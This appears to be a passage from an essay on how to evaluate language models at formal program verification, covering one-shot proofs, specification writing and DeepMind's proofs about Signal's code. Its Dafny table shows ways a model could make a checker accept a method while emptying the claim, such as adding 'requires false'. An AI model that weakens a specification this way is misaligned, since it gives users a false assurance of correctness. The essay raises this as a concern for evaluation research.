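The simplest test would be to give a model new programs, allow one attempt at each proof without feedback from the proof checker, and ask how confident it is in the proof before checking it. A model that understands the argument should often succeed and should usually report low confidence when it fails. Success rates after many rounds of repair don't measure either ability.

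This would also help explain a result from work on the software of the Monad blockchain. According to a summary on the link site Backlist, leading models missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when asked to write Rocq proofs. Perhaps writing a proof forces a model to consider cases that it skips in a review, or perhaps Rocq's error messages led it to the bugs. If the models still found the bugs when they wrote proofs without access to Rocq, the error messages couldn't be why.

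Choosing a specification is harder to score because the checker can't verify that a specification captures what people want. *CLEVER*, a benchmark of programming problems in Lean, provides reference specifications for comparison. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of CLEVER's problems, though the benchmark's stricter scoring accepted only 81.3% on its error-free portion. This is decent evidence that Claude can turn a description of a short program into a formal claim.

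For larger systems, people have kept control of the specifications, as in the work by Shlyakhtun and colleagues. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on some 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine semantics. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that models find real bugs when they formalise code by themselves, but say this does not yet show whether the code is correct.

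A counterexample would test whether a model can correct a claim without emptying it. Suppose a model claims that `Total` is right for every integer, and we point out that it never ends for −3. The model could make Dafny accept the method in several ways:

| Change | What the proof then establishes |
|---|---|
| Add `requires n >= 0` | The method ends with the right sum for every n from 0 up |
| Drop `m >= 0` and allow endless loops with `decreases *` | *If* the method ends, the sum is right |
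| Add `requires false` | Nothing about any input |

The verdict alone gives a model no basis for choosing one change over another. If the model also tracks what its claim means, it should restrict the claim to n ≥ 0, or at least explain that the claim no longer guarantees an answer for every input. Researchers could score these choices over many programs, including some where the model should repair the code and leave the claim unchanged.

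*AlphaProof Code*, a German news article, reports that DeepMind ran a test close to this one, putting two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code (Schock, 2026). In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, so it didn't just search for a way to certify whatever it received. Two known bugs are a small sample, though, and the result again depends on both the agents and the checker.
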